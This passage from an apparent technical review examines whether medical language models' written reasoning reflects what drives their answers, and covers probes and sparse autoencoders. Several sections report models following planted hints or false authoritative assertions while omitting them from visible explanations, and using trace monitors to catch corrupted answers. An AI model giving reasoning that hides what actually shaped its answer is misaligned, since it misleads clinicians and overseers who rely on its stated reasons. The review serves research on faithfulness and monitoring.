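| Physicians: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
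| Physicians: appropriate urgency | 3.97 | 3.50 | 3.43 |
| Physicians: potential harm (lower is better) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Laypeople: actionability | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Laypeople: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

The physicians saw clear differences in accuracy but almost none in logical consistency, so a less accurate answer can still be logically consistent. Laypeople gave GPT-5 and Claude nearly the same score for trustworthiness (3.98 and 3.91), although the physicians thought GPT-5 was more accurate and less likely to do harm. GPT-5 answers that physicians rated as more accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to understand. Agreement among the raters was only moderate. The ratings measure medical quality and plausibility rather than faithfulness, because physicians cannot tell from an answer what produced it.

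### What the redactions and hints can prove

Afolabi and colleagues conclude that the reasoning steps often don't drive the predictions, but their redaction experiment is weak evidence for this. It removes material from the question, not from the reasoning, and the model then answers the altered question from scratch. The result shows whether the answer depends on a fact the model cited, but not whether writing the reasoning step affected the answer.

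A low figure doesn't show that the model didn't use the fact, either. In the team's example, a baby boy with Chediak-Higashi syndrome has recurrent bacterial infections, light skin with silver hair, and white blood cells with large vacuoles full of microbes. Redacting "recurrent bacterial infections" removes little information, because the next sentence says that he has been in hospital several times with bacterial infections. Even removing every mention of the infections might not change the answer, because the other findings also suggest the diagnosis. If any two of three findings are enough for a diagnosis, removing one at a time will never change it, and a doctor who used all three would score zero on this test. The team acknowledges that removing single steps gives only a lower bound on their influence.

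The paper also reports that removals helped more often than they hurt, but this is true only as a comparison of rates. For GPT-5, the 31% rate of help applies to the 8 questions it first got wrong, and the 5% rate of harm applies to the 92 it first got right. That is roughly 2.5 questions gained and 4.6 lost, which is consistent with the fall in its accuracy from 92% to 90%. For Claude, the main text gives a fall of one percentage point, but the appendix gives a fall of eight, which is consistent with the rates in the table.

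The hint experiment is better evidence, because the hint plainly caused many of the answers and two of the models never mentioned it. But following the hint was not necessarily bad reasoning, since the prompt stated as fact that the option was correct and gave no reason to doubt it. A student told the same by an examiner would probably choose that option too. The reasoning was unfaithful when it left out the hint. Claude followed the wrong hint 80% of the time, whether or not it mentioned the hint.

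*MedOmni-45°* (Ji, Guo and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built around hints. It has 1,804 questions and seven kinds of hint, including a supposed guideline, a user's suggestion and a highlighted option. The team scored seven models on accuracy without hints, resistance to hints, and faithfulness. They combined the last two into a safety score and plotted it against accuracy. A model on the 45° diagonal would balance safety and accuracy. No model got past that line, and QwQ-32B came closest at 43.81°.

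The faithfulness score has a flaw, at least as printed. It is the number of runs in which the hint changed the answer and the reasoning mentioned the hint, divided by the number of all runs. A model that ignored every hint would therefore score 0, while one that followed every hint and mentioned them in its reasoning would score 1. For resistance, the first model would score 1 and the second 0, so a simple average of the two scores would rate the models as equally safe. Dividing by only the runs in which the hint changed the answer would fix this.

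### Hidden traces mention more than visible answers

Afolabi and colleagues could read only the visible explanations, and the withheld traces may have mentioned the hints. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, compared traces with responses. They added one false sentence to each of 8,627 questions, either an invented clinical claim that favoured a wrong option or a bare assertion that the option was correct. The bare assertion misled the models more often. GPT-5.4 chose the false option 49% of the time after an assertion and 21% after an invented claim, while gpt-oss-120b, a large open model, chose it 62% and 43% of the time.

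On a subset of 1,153 questions, reasoning traces mentioned the false sentence 81% to 98% of the time, depending on the model and the kind of sentence. Visible responses mentioned it 7% to 90% of the time. They omitted bare assertions, which misled the models most, more often than invented claims. GPT-5.4's responses, for example, omitted 87% of the assertions and 52% of the claims.

When the assertion was attributed to an authority, GPT-5.4 chose the false option 71 percentage points more often, compared with only 4 points when it was attributed to the patient. This suggests that the models take the source into account, which supports the more charitable reading of hint-following. Such deference is still a risk in a hospital, where a mistaken diagnosis can pass from one note to the next until it looks like established history.

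### Reasoning that misses a changed fact

*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) changed clinical facts in questions from four medical benchmarks and tested 14 models, mostly small open ones. One question asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. After the team changed "acute" to "chronic", Llama-3.1-8B still reasoned about acute mountain sickness and again chose acetazolamide.

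In 72.9% of cases where the team negated a finding, reversed a severity or changed the patient's age or sex, the open models' reasoning did not mention the new detail and their answer stayed the same. The figure was 74.3% when a second model judged meaning rather than matching words.

Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and between them judged the original answer still defensible in 98.5%, so a model that kept its answer was usually not making a mistake. The evidence against the models is therefore only that their reasoning didn't mention the change, and good reasoning can sometimes ignore a patient's age. Text that describes the wrong disease, as in the mountain sickness example, is harder to excuse.

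Two further tests don't rely on what the text mentions. In one, the team deleted, swapped or altered steps in the reasoning, and for 11 of the 14 models accuracy moved by no more than 1.6 percentage points. However, the models still had the question and could write new steps to fill a gap. In the other test, nine open models answered without writing any reasoning, and the typical model did about as well as with it. Small models evidently gain little from written reasoning on questions like these. Xu and colleagues call such reasoning "decorative", meaning that it doesn't drive the answer. They point out that this is a weaker claim than unfaithfulness, which requires the text to misdescribe what drove the answer.

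The result may not hold for harder problems. Barez and colleagues discuss the view that a model has to use the intermediate steps it writes when a problem is too complex to solve without them, but not when it can answer from memory.

### Do correct answers have worse reasons?

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, gave 150 MedQA questions to six models and proposed three metrics.

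The Explanation Stability Index measures whether a model reasons in similar words each time. The team ran each question ten times, turned each piece of reasoning into a vector e, and averaged the cosine similarity over all 45 pairs:

ESI = [2 / n(n − 1)] Σ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ), for i < j, with n = 10

The Causal Faithfulness Score is the share of the cited concepts C whose removal from the question q changes the answer A:

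CFS = |{c ∈ C : A(q without c) ≠ A(q)}| / |C|

GPT-4o-mini wrote three paraphrases of each question. The Perturbation Stability Score is the share of these paraphrases that get the same answer as the original question.

On average, removing a cited concept changed the answer only 23.3% of the time. Surprisingly, the causal score averaged 0.212 for correct answers and 0.398 for incorrect ones. Bolla and colleagues call this the correctness paradox and suggest that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and rationalise those answers afterwards.

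| Model | Accuracy | CFS, correct answers | CFS, incorrect answers | CFS, all answers | Answers changed by a paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.79 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.83 | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| MedGemma | 0.87 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
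| OpenBioLLM | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.51 |

The last column supports a more mundane explanation. When a model is unsure, almost any edit can change its answer, and that answer is also more likely to be wrong. For GLM-4.7, MiniMax and OpenBioLLM, a paraphrase meant to keep every fact changed the answer at least as often as removing a cited concept did. The causal score doesn't subtract this background rate, so it partly measures the model's uncertainty. The team's other results also fit this explanation. The score was lower when a model gave the same answer on every run (a correlation of −0.47) and higher on harder questions.

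Redundant clues would also lower the score on easy questions, which are the ones models get right. The team lists this as a limitation. In their worked example, about a newborn, two of the concepts GPT-4o-mini cited were "DiGeorge syndrome" and "hypoparathyroidism". These are conclusions rather than findings, and the printed case summary mentions neither, so it isn't clear what the team removed from the question to test them.

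A correct answer still isn't evidence that the stated reasons produced it. But the paradox doesn't show that correct answers come with less faithful reasoning. To show that, researchers would have to compare the edits with irrelevant ones of the same size, on questions about which the model was equally confident.

### Using the reasoning or deferring to it

Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, avoided several of these problems by editing the reasoning itself. They studied LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, two models that answer questions about medical images. After a model had written its reasoning, the team changed one clinical detail, such as whether a mass was present, and worked out which answer the edited text implied. They then checked whether the model switched to that answer. As a control, they reworded the reasoning without changing its facts, and at most 3.3%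 of answers changed.

A model might adopt the implied answer because it uses its reasoning, or because it defers to any text that looks authoritative, which is called sycophancy when it defers to a user. To distinguish between these explanations, the team presented the same edited text either as labelled evidence in the prompt or as if the model had just written it and only had to complete the answer.

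LLaVA-Med switched to the answer implied by the text in 33.3% of cases when the text was presented as evidence and in 73.5% when it was presented as the model's own words. For MedGemma, the figures were 55.9% and 61.6%. Deleting an instruction to trust the evidence made no clear difference to LLaVA-Med, but it lowered MedGemma's rate of changing its answer by 9 percentage points, so some of MedGemma's apparent use of the evidence was due to the instruction. MedGemma also followed text attributed to a "senior radiologist" slightly more often than identical text attributed to a "medical student", while LLaVA-Med showed no such difference.

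These models can use what they have written, but the task made this easy. LLaVA-Med's reasoning averaged under 11 words, and a sentence saying that the heart is enlarged all but answers the question of whether it is. The experiment also shows only how the text affects the answer and doesn't explain why the model wrote that text. Even on this easy task, swapping left and right in the reasoning often had no effect. The answer changed to match in only 17.2% of 29 cases for LLaVA-Med and 47.4% of 38 cases for MedGemma, though these samples are small. A clinician should check against the image whether the model has named the correct side.

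### The case against treating it as an explanation

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* defines an explanation as faithful if it identifies the causally important factors behind an output and correctly describes how they led to it. The answer must depend on the stated steps, and nothing important may be missing. Barez and colleagues also ask for sound reasoning, but they concede that this isn't strictly necessary, since a model can itself reason badly. Soundness is a matter of whether the content is correct.

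The next premise is that written reasoning often fails these conditions. Besides the studies of hints, the evidence offered includes models that miscalculate a triangle's side as 16 and then use the correct value, 13, without noting the change. It also includes Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59. The explanation described carrying digits, but researchers who examined the model's internals found that it also relied on a kind of lookup table for sums of roughly that size.

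They then argue that these failures have a structural cause, because a transformer does many things in parallel and can often reach the same answer by several routes, while a written chain is a single sequence. Training has reduced the problem but not removed it. Their last premise is that 217 of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought relied on it as an account of the model's computation, including 14 of the 35 medical papers.

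They conclude that a chain of thought is not enough to explain a model without further checks. Their structural premise is the weakest, because a short summary of a parallel process can still be accurate, and their own definition allows an explanation to leave out most of the computation. The conclusion holds without that premise, since one documented type of failure is enough to make checking necessary.

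Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the evidence from hints. Reasoning that leaves out a hint may be incomplete rather than false, they argue, and it can still carry the hint's influence. They tested this on general-knowledge questions by separating two effects. Let x be the question and c the reasoning written for it, let x_h be the question with a hint and c_h the reasoning written for that, and let p be the probability of the hinted answer:

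Direct effect = average of p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

Indirect effect = average of p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

The indirect effect is measured with the original question, so any rise must come through the reasoning. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the indirect effect was above zero for all three of the smaller models tested, even though their reasoning never mentioned the professor. A model that omits the hint once may mention it on another try. For one model, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts was close to 90%. The smaller models rarely mentioned hints hidden in metadata, however many attempts they made. The automatic judge that looked for mentions had a precision of only 36%, but two of the study's other tests gave similar results when limited to reasoning that contained none of the hint's words.

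Linzmayer and Elhadad found something similar in medicine. They took 40 traces in which a small reasoning model had adopted a false answer without mentioning the false sentence, and placed the opening part of each trace after the original question. The false answer typically reached a probability of one half about a third of the way through the trace when the false sentence was an invented clinical claim, and nearly three quarters of the way through when it was a bare assertion.

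This reply shows that a model's failure to mention the hint doesn't mean its reasoning did nothing. But a reader who sees a single piece of reasoning, slanted by a hint it never mentions, still can't tell from it what caused the answer. Sixteen attempts might reveal the hint, but only to a reader who already suspects there is one.

### What a doctor can still do with it

Suppose a model recommends stopping a drug because the patient's kidney function has fallen. A doctor can check the blood results and the guideline. If the fall is real and the guideline supports stopping, the doctor has a good reason to stop, regardless of how the model reached its recommendation. If the results are normal, the doctor has caught an error that a recommendation without reasons would have hidden. Written reasoning can also bring up a diagnosis or an interaction that the doctor hadn't considered. These benefits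 depend on checking the record, however convincing the text is.

The doctor can't conclude from the reasoning that the model would have advised continuing the drug if the kidneys had been healthy. To check, someone has to change the kidney result and ask again, preferably several times, because answers vary from run to run. The reasoning also doesn't rule out other influences, such as a mistaken diagnosis in the referral letter.

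Full reasoning traces are more useful than visible responses for catching such influences. Linzmayer and Elhadad had a second model look for answers corrupted by false context, with the threshold set so that it wrongly flagged 5% of sound answers. The second model caught 78% of the corrupted answers when it read an open model's trace and had guidance on what to look for, but at most 32% when it read visible responses. With most closed models, hospitals see only the visible response.

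## Probes: what information a model holds

An investigator with an open-weight model can examine its activations as well as its written output. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from those activations, such as whether a case is urgent. Training the probe doesn't change the model's weights.

### Fitting a linear probe

To build a probe for urgency, the investigator runs a few thousand clinical notes through the model and saves one vector h per note, often the residual stream at the last token of a chosen layer. Clinicians label each note as urgent or not. The investigator then fits a logistic regression, which looks for weights w and a constant b that make

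p(urgent) = σ(w · h + b)

high for the urgent notes and low for the others. Here w · h means multiplying the matching entries of the two vectors and adding up the products. The last step is to test the probe, usually by AUROC, on patients whose notes played no part in the fitting.

Real activation vectors have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the fitting gives w = (2, −1) and b = −1. A new note with h = (2, 1) gets 2 × 2 − 1 − 1 = 2, and σ(2) is 0.88, so the probe classes it as urgent. A note with h = (1, 2) gets −1, and σ(−1) is 0.27. Notes at (1, 1) and (2, 3) both get exactly 0.5 because the probe measures position along one direction and ignores the rest of the vector.

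Two mistakes can inflate a probe's test score. The first is including the same patient's notes in both the training and test data, because the probe can then score well by using details specific to that patient. The second is trying every layer and reporting the best test score, which is partly due to chance. To avoid this, investigators need to choose the layer using data separate from the test set.

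### A map of medical knowledge in five models

In *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models* (2025), Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo looked for the layers where open models represent medical information. They studied Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B, its medical version MedGemma 27B, Qwen 32B and GPT-OSS 120B, and published the study at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026.

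The team combined four methods instead of fitting ordinary probes. They used UMAP, which compresses activations into a few dimensions while trying to keep nearby points together, and measured how well the compressed points formed groups. They computed gradients to see which layers' weights most affected an answer. They removed one layer at a time and had GPT-4o grade how much the response worsened. They also ran two prompts with different answers, copied one layer's output from one run into the other, and measured how far the answer switched.

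For Llama, whose 80 layers count from 0, the map looks like this:

| Information | Layers |
|---|---|
| Age | 0–5 |
| Symptoms | 0–9 and 15–40 |
| Diseases | 0–5, possibly 27–37 |
| Drugs | 15–45 |
| Drug dosage | Somewhere in 0–40; the methods disagree |

Most of this is in the first half of the model. In Qwen and GPT-OSS, most of the analyses pointed to the second half, so a map of one model does not reliably show where information is held in another. The evidence for some rows is also weaker than the use of four methods suggests. For age, the gradient test used a question about when a person legally becomes an adult, and the layer-removal test used one about global life expectancy. Neither question requires the model to represent a patient's age.

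The team measured grouping with the silhouette score, s = (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is a point's average distance to its own group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. A score near 1 means tight, separate groups, and a score near 0 means overlapping ones. In Llama, drugs scored 0.19 at the best layer when grouped by medical specialty and 0.07 when grouped by mechanism of action. Statins and beta blockers, for example, are both heart drugs but work in different ways. Even 0.19 is a loose grouping, and the margins of error (0.13 and 0.08) are large. In the other four models, the two scores differed by 0.03 or less.

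In Gemma and MedGemma, the UMAP points for different prompts collapse at intermediate layers and spread out again by the final ones. Marinescu and colleagues think the intermediate layers may be wasting capacity. The information that distinguishes the prompts must still be present there, though, because each layer works only from the previous layer's output, and the later layers still distinguish the prompts. UMAP may display the differences badly, for example if a few very large activation values shared by every prompt obscure them. A linear probe on the full activations at those layers could test this.

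### Information held and information used

Suppose a probe predicts urgency from layer 20 activations with an AUROC of 0.95. The investigator chose the label and fitted the direction, and later layers may not use that direction. The model could therefore encode urgency but still give the same advice if that information were removed.

High accuracy may also reflect the probe's capacity more than how the model organises information, because a probe with enough parameters and training data can learn almost any labelling of its inputs. To test for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which it kept wherever it appeared. They then trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. Since the labels are meaningless, the probe can only memorise them. They defined selectivity as the accuracy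 on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task.

They tested part-of-speech probes on ELMo, an older language model. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The two probes would have seemed equally good from real-task accuracy alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for baselines but objects that this control is an unnaturally simple memorisation task, because it gives each word only one label, whereas a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text.

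Control tasks concern the probe, and an investigator who wants to know whether the model uses the information has to intervene on the model. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced a way to do this: erase the information from the activations, let the model continue, and see whether its behaviour changes. In the simplest version, the investigator subtracts the part of h that lies along the probe's direction:

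h′ = h − [(w · h) / (w · w)] w

In the earlier example, removing this direction moves the urgent note from (2, 1) to (0.8, 1.6) and leaves the other note at (1, 2). The probe now gives both notes a probability of 0.27, so it can't separate them. If the model still recommends admission for the first patient but not the second, it wasn't relying on this direction. *Amnesic Probing* reports that for grammatical properties, high probe accuracy often did not mean that the model used the property to predict words.

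Removing any information from the activations may hurt performance, so the test needs a comparison. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) sets out the full procedure: establishing that the information is present, removing it to see whether performance drops, checking that the drop is larger than when the same amount of random information is removed, and adding the information back to see whether performance recovers.

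It can be hard to tell whether a model uses the information a probe finds in it. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) examined wrong answers by Llama 3.1 8B to MedQA questions that the model got right in at least 60% of its attempts. Liu calls this pattern overthinking. Removing the direction associated with overthinking at one layer lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, whereas removing random directions raised it by 0.3 points on average, so the direction does matter to the answers. But by Liu's measure, about 88% of the direction coincided with a general difference between right and wrong answers, and removing it corrected 131 answers while making 177 correct ones wrong. The model might need that direction for ordinary medical reasoning, in which case the drop in accuracy doesn't show whether the model uses any record of its own overthinking.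 Liu also notes that in clinical triage, a probe read a hazard signal with an AUROC of 98%, but four interventions failed to exploit it.

### A probe that detects the hospital

Suppose an investigator collects 100 notes from each of two hospitals to test whether a model represents pneumonia. Hospital A's notes come from its chest clinic, so pneumonia is much more common in them. The probe happens to learn a direction that encodes the hospital, perhaps from the layout of the notes, and gives every note from the same hospital the same score.

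| | Notes with pneumonia | Notes without | Probe's score for every note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 80 | 20 | 0.8 |
| Hospital B | 20 | 80 | 0.2 |

This probe has an accuracy of 80% and an AUROC of 0.80, and it does just as well on new patients from the same two hospitals. Its probabilities also match the true rates. Retraining it on shuffled labels lowers accuracy to about 50%, but that doesn't show that the probe detects pneumonia, because shuffling also breaks the link between pneumonia and the hospital. Testing each hospital separately reveals the failure, since the AUROC within either one is 0.5. If the two hospitals later swapped their rates of pneumonia, accuracy would fall to 20%.

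Removing the direction would mislead the investigator too. The model's diagnoses might stay the same because it never used information about the hospital, and the investigator would wrongly conclude that it doesn't use its information about pneumonia.

Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification*, studied patients' social histories from two sources. Drug abuse was recorded in 41.1% of the 2,528 notes from the University of Washington and 19.8% of the 1,877 from MIMIC, a difference probably due to how each site sampled its notes. Predicting drug abuse from the source alone would give an AUROC of about 0.62. The team fitted logistic regressions to vectors from a small encoder, then varied each source's rate of drug abuse in the test set. Performance fell as more of the positive notes came from MIMIC. Adjusting for the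 source made performance steadier, but slightly worse when more of the positives came from Washington.

Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, found the same weakness in fully trained text classifiers. They made the outcome about four times as common in one source as in the other during training, then reversed the ratio in the test. Accuracy in the worst combination of source and outcome was 0.83 for drug abuse and 0.37 for predicting death from MIMIC notes. Discarding training notes until the sources were balanced raised these to 0.87 and 0.47, and none of fifteen more elaborate methods did better.

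Clinical text contains much more information than the diagnosis. *CausaLM* (2020) uses the example of a classifier that relies on one doctor's wordy style and fails on a colleague's terse notes, and *Write It Like You See It* (2022) reports that simple word counts could predict a patient's race with an AUROC of around 0.8. Vaidyanathan and colleagues say investigators also have to rule out note length and the mere presence of disease names as cues. Medical images have the same problem. In *Development of Hybrid Deep Learning Systems*, a study of ultrasound images pooled from two datasets, a classifier that recognised only which dataset an image came from would have scored 79.35%, higher than five of the eleven actual classifiers.

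### Predicting a wrong answer

A probe that detects errors would be useful in a hospital because it could flag doubtful answers for human review. Researchers have tried reading the model's activations at different moments. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, gave the model a question and a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and probed the activations before the model replied. Jafar, Ghani and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?*, gave the model only the question and tried to predict, before it wrote an answer, whether that answer would be wrong. Liu's probe read the activations at the end of a finished answer.

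| | Models | AUROC on similar data | AUROC on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues | Four, with 2 to 8 billion parameters | 0.775 | 0.12 lower on one exam set, 0.21 lower on another |
| Jafar and colleagues | Gemma 3 4B | 0.624 | 0.558 |
| Liu | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.716 | 0.610 |

Liu's new data were unseen MedQA questions, answered with less randomness than in training. All of these models are small by current standards.

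Mishra and colleagues looked for what breaks the transfer by changing one factor at a time. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite 500 MedQA questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, as textbook prose, a patient's question, a clinical note and casual internet talk. The score of a probe trained on the textbook versions fell by about 0.10 on the other styles, and fell most on clinical notes. Moving to unfamiliar medical specialties lowered the score by only 0.03. The score fell by 0.21 on MedMCQA, a set of Indian entrance exam questions, and recasting 100 of those questions in MedQA's format made no difference.

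After ruling out other explanations, the team suspects that the cause is how MedMCQA's questions are built, most plausibly their wrong options. If so, the probe had partly learned what wrong options in MedQA look like. AUROC fell to 0.488 in the shuffled-label control, but that doesn't rule out this possibility, for the reason given in the hospital example. The team nevertheless takes the control result as confirmation that the probe detects correctness.

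On the two larger models, the model's own probability of replying "yes" worked about as well as the probe. The probe's scores were also unusable as probabilities, because they differed from the true rate of correct answers by about 34 percentage points on average, and by 13.5 after a standard correction. *Probing Hidden States for Calibrated, Alignment-Resistant Predictions in LLMs* (2025) describes a probe that learns prediction and calibration together. Mishra and colleagues cite its reported reduction in calibration error of up to 96% on MedMCQA.

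Jafar and colleagues used nine sets of medical questions, from exams to patient forums. Their probes averaged 0.558 on a new set, with scores ranging from 0.378, worse than guessing, to 0.808. Training on eight sets and testing on the ninth gave 0.627. Keeping only 250 of the 2,560 entries in each activation vector raised this to as much as 0.689, but 250 entries picked at random reached 0.677. Most of the improvement therefore came from making the probe smaller rather than from finding the entries that signal error. Of the 250 entries in the best-scoring selection, only 10.7% had the same direction of association with errors in all eight training sets. The others tended to be associated with errors in some sets and with correct answers in others, which is hard to reconcile with a single internal marker of an upcoming error.

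A probe trained on the medical sets was no better than chance at predicting errors in reading comprehension (0.500), and a probe trained on reading comprehension did no better on the medical sets (0.489). The figures for single sets are rough because another model judged the medical answers, and three of the forum and consultation sets had only 8 to 10 errors in their test data.

Research outside medicine suggests that how well a probe transfers depends on the model. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a correctness probe on Llama kept 81% of its advantage over a trivial baseline when tested on other question sets, while probes on Gemma and Qwen did worse than the baseline on average. Results from Gemma alone may therefore be too pessimistic, although Llama lost 0.20 on MedMCQA in the medical tests. Studies also disagree about whether one linear direction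 is enough. Mishra and colleagues gained only 0.037 from a nonlinear probe, but *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) reports that a single linear direction misses part of the signal that transfers.

Even a weak signal can have some use. When Liu kept only the 60% of MedQA answers that the probe scored as most reliable, accuracy rose by 5.5 points to 72.3%. Agreement among ten sampled answers predicted correctness better, with an AUROC of 0.804, but measuring it takes ten times the computation.

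### A warning without a reason

Suppose the probe gives a dosing recommendation an 80% chance of being wrong. The model may never have learned the right dose, or it may have misread the patient's weight or followed a mistaken referral letter. The probe returns the same number in each case. It may also have learned only that the model often fails on dosing questions, in which case the number reflects nothing specific to this answer. A doctor who sees the warning has reason to look up the dose, but can't tell from the warning what to correct.

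Liu trained a probe to sort wrong answers into three types: factual errors, faulty logic from correct facts, and overthinking. It was right 51.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The categories themselves are uncertain, since two senior medical students who labelled a sample agreed only moderately on the types. Even a correct label would not show which fact was wrong or which step failed.

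## Features: the medical concepts found inside models

A probe can detect only properties that someone has labeled. To discover which concepts a model represents without listing them beforehand, researchers look for features, which are directions in the model's activations that ideally correspond to one concept each. They look for features rather than inspect individual neurons, the entries of an activation vector, because most neurons respond to many unrelated things.

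### Why one neuron responds to many things

A network learns more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts have to share neurons (Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues, *MedSAE*, 2025). Researchers call this superposition. *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a viewpoint article for doctors, gives heart failure and anxiety as examples of concepts that a model spreads over many neurons.

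A model with only two neurons could represent three concepts as directions, with heart failure as (1, 0), anxiety as (0, 1) and pneumonia as (0.6, 0.8). A note about heart failure at strength 2 gives the activations (2, 0), and a note about pneumonia at strength 2 gives (1.2, 1.6). The first neuron is active for both notes, so watching it alone doesn't reveal which disease a note is about. The directions can still be told apart as long as each note involves few concepts.

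### A sparse autoencoder, step by step

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model, whose own weights stay fixed. Its encoder turns an activation vector h into a much longer list z of feature strengths, most of them zero. Its decoder then tries to rebuild h from that list:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts the weights to minimise, over many activations,

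L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

The squared distance penalises poor reconstruction, the sum penalises descriptions that use many or strong features, and λ sets the balance between them. Some versions enforce sparsity differently. TopK keeps only the K strongest features, while JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature and sets values below it to zero.

Suppose a TopK autoencoder with K = 1 has learned the three directions above and scores each feature by taking the dot product of its direction with h. The pneumonia note, (1.2, 1.6), gets scores of 1.2 for heart failure, 1.6 for anxiety and 2.0 for pneumonia. The encoder keeps only pneumonia, and the decoder returns 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), a perfect reconstruction.

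A patient with heart failure at strength 1.2 and anxiety at strength 1.6 would again produce the activations (1.2, 1.6), so the autoencoder would report pneumonia, again with a perfect reconstruction. The version with a λ penalty would give the same wrong answer, because the penalty is smaller for one feature at 2.0 than for two that add up to 2.8. Such coincidences are much less likely in activation vectors with thousands of entries. But the autoencoder always selects a sparse description, which need not be the true one.

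### How features get their names

Training produces numbered features without names. To name one, a person or a language model reads passages that activate it and proposes a description. The description then needs testing on new passages.

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, automated both describing features and testing the descriptions. They gave GPT-4o-mini 40 passages for each feature and asked for a description, then had a model use the description to predict which new passages would activate the feature. The predictions had an F1 score of 1.00 for an infectious mononucleosis feature and 0.94 for a taste sensations feature.

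A high score means that the description predicts when the feature fires, but the feature may not represent a medical concept. One feature on the team's list of clinically relevant features, with an F1 of 0.97, fires on the letters "lapse", as in a prolapsed heart valve and a prolapsed uterus. These conditions have little in common except the word. In a general-purpose autoencoder, a feature for the word "often" scored 0.98.

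Renzulli and colleagues similarly used an autoencoder to find features in MedCLIP, a model that links chest X-rays with their reports. MedGemma named each feature from the images that activated it most, then used the name to pick out matching images from an even mix of matching and non-matching ones. Its accuracy exceeded 70% for 21 features, compared with two of MedCLIP's own neurons. These counts somewhat overstate the autoencoder's advantage because it had 16 times as many units, though the team also reports that a larger share of its units were well named. The highest accuracy was 82%, for a feature involving severe fluid in the lungs.

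Human experts can also disagree about what a feature means. According to *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, if a feature fires on chest pain, the ST segment of a heart trace and troponin, some doctors might label it "myocardial infarction" and others "unstable angina", which are different diagnoses. The article recommends recording such disagreements instead of settling them by majority vote.

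Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic doubt in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies. They describe a comparison in which autoencoders trained on models with random weights got interpretability scores similar to those for trained models in several settings. A model with random weights has learned nothing, so these scores can reflect patterns already present in the text. They therefore treat every feature name as a hypothesis to test on passages that resemble examples of the concept but lack it.

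### Training on medical text alone

An autoencoder has a fixed number of features. O'Neill and colleagues argue that when one is trained on all kinds of text, common patterns take up most of these features and few are left for medicine. They trained their own autoencoders on layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, using about 195,000 medical questions with their answers. They compared them with GemmaScope, a public set of general-purpose autoencoders for the same models.

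The main measure was the fraction of variance explained, 1 − Var(h − ĥ) / Var(h), which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always returning the average activation. The medical autoencoders scored about 15% to 20% higher at every level of sparsity. Replacing the model's real activations with their reconstructions also harmed its predictions less. The remaining error was smaller and harder to predict linearly from the activations, which suggests that the medical autoencoders had missed fewer features.

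The evidence on interpretability is weaker because the example features were selected and the compared scores came from autoencoders of different sizes, with about 65,000 and 32,000 features. The medical autoencoder's examples include the hair cells of the inner ear and the enzyme catalase, while GemmaScope's include "a" and "an" and forms of the verb "get".

The team tested both kinds of autoencoder only on medical text, so it did not measure how much breadth is lost by training on medical text alone. Of the training examples, 183,000 were MedMCQA exam questions. O'Neill and colleagues cite evidence that the training text determines which features appear. Autoencoders trained on general text lacked features for refusing a request, while ones trained on chats had them. A medical-only autoencoder could therefore fail to show a cause of error that isn't medical. In the earlier example of a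 recommendation that depended on the name of the intensive care unit, an autoencoder trained on exam questions might well have no feature for that name.

Even very large general autoencoders have gaps too. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but an autoencoder with 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them. The absence of a feature is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the concept.

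### Different runs, different features

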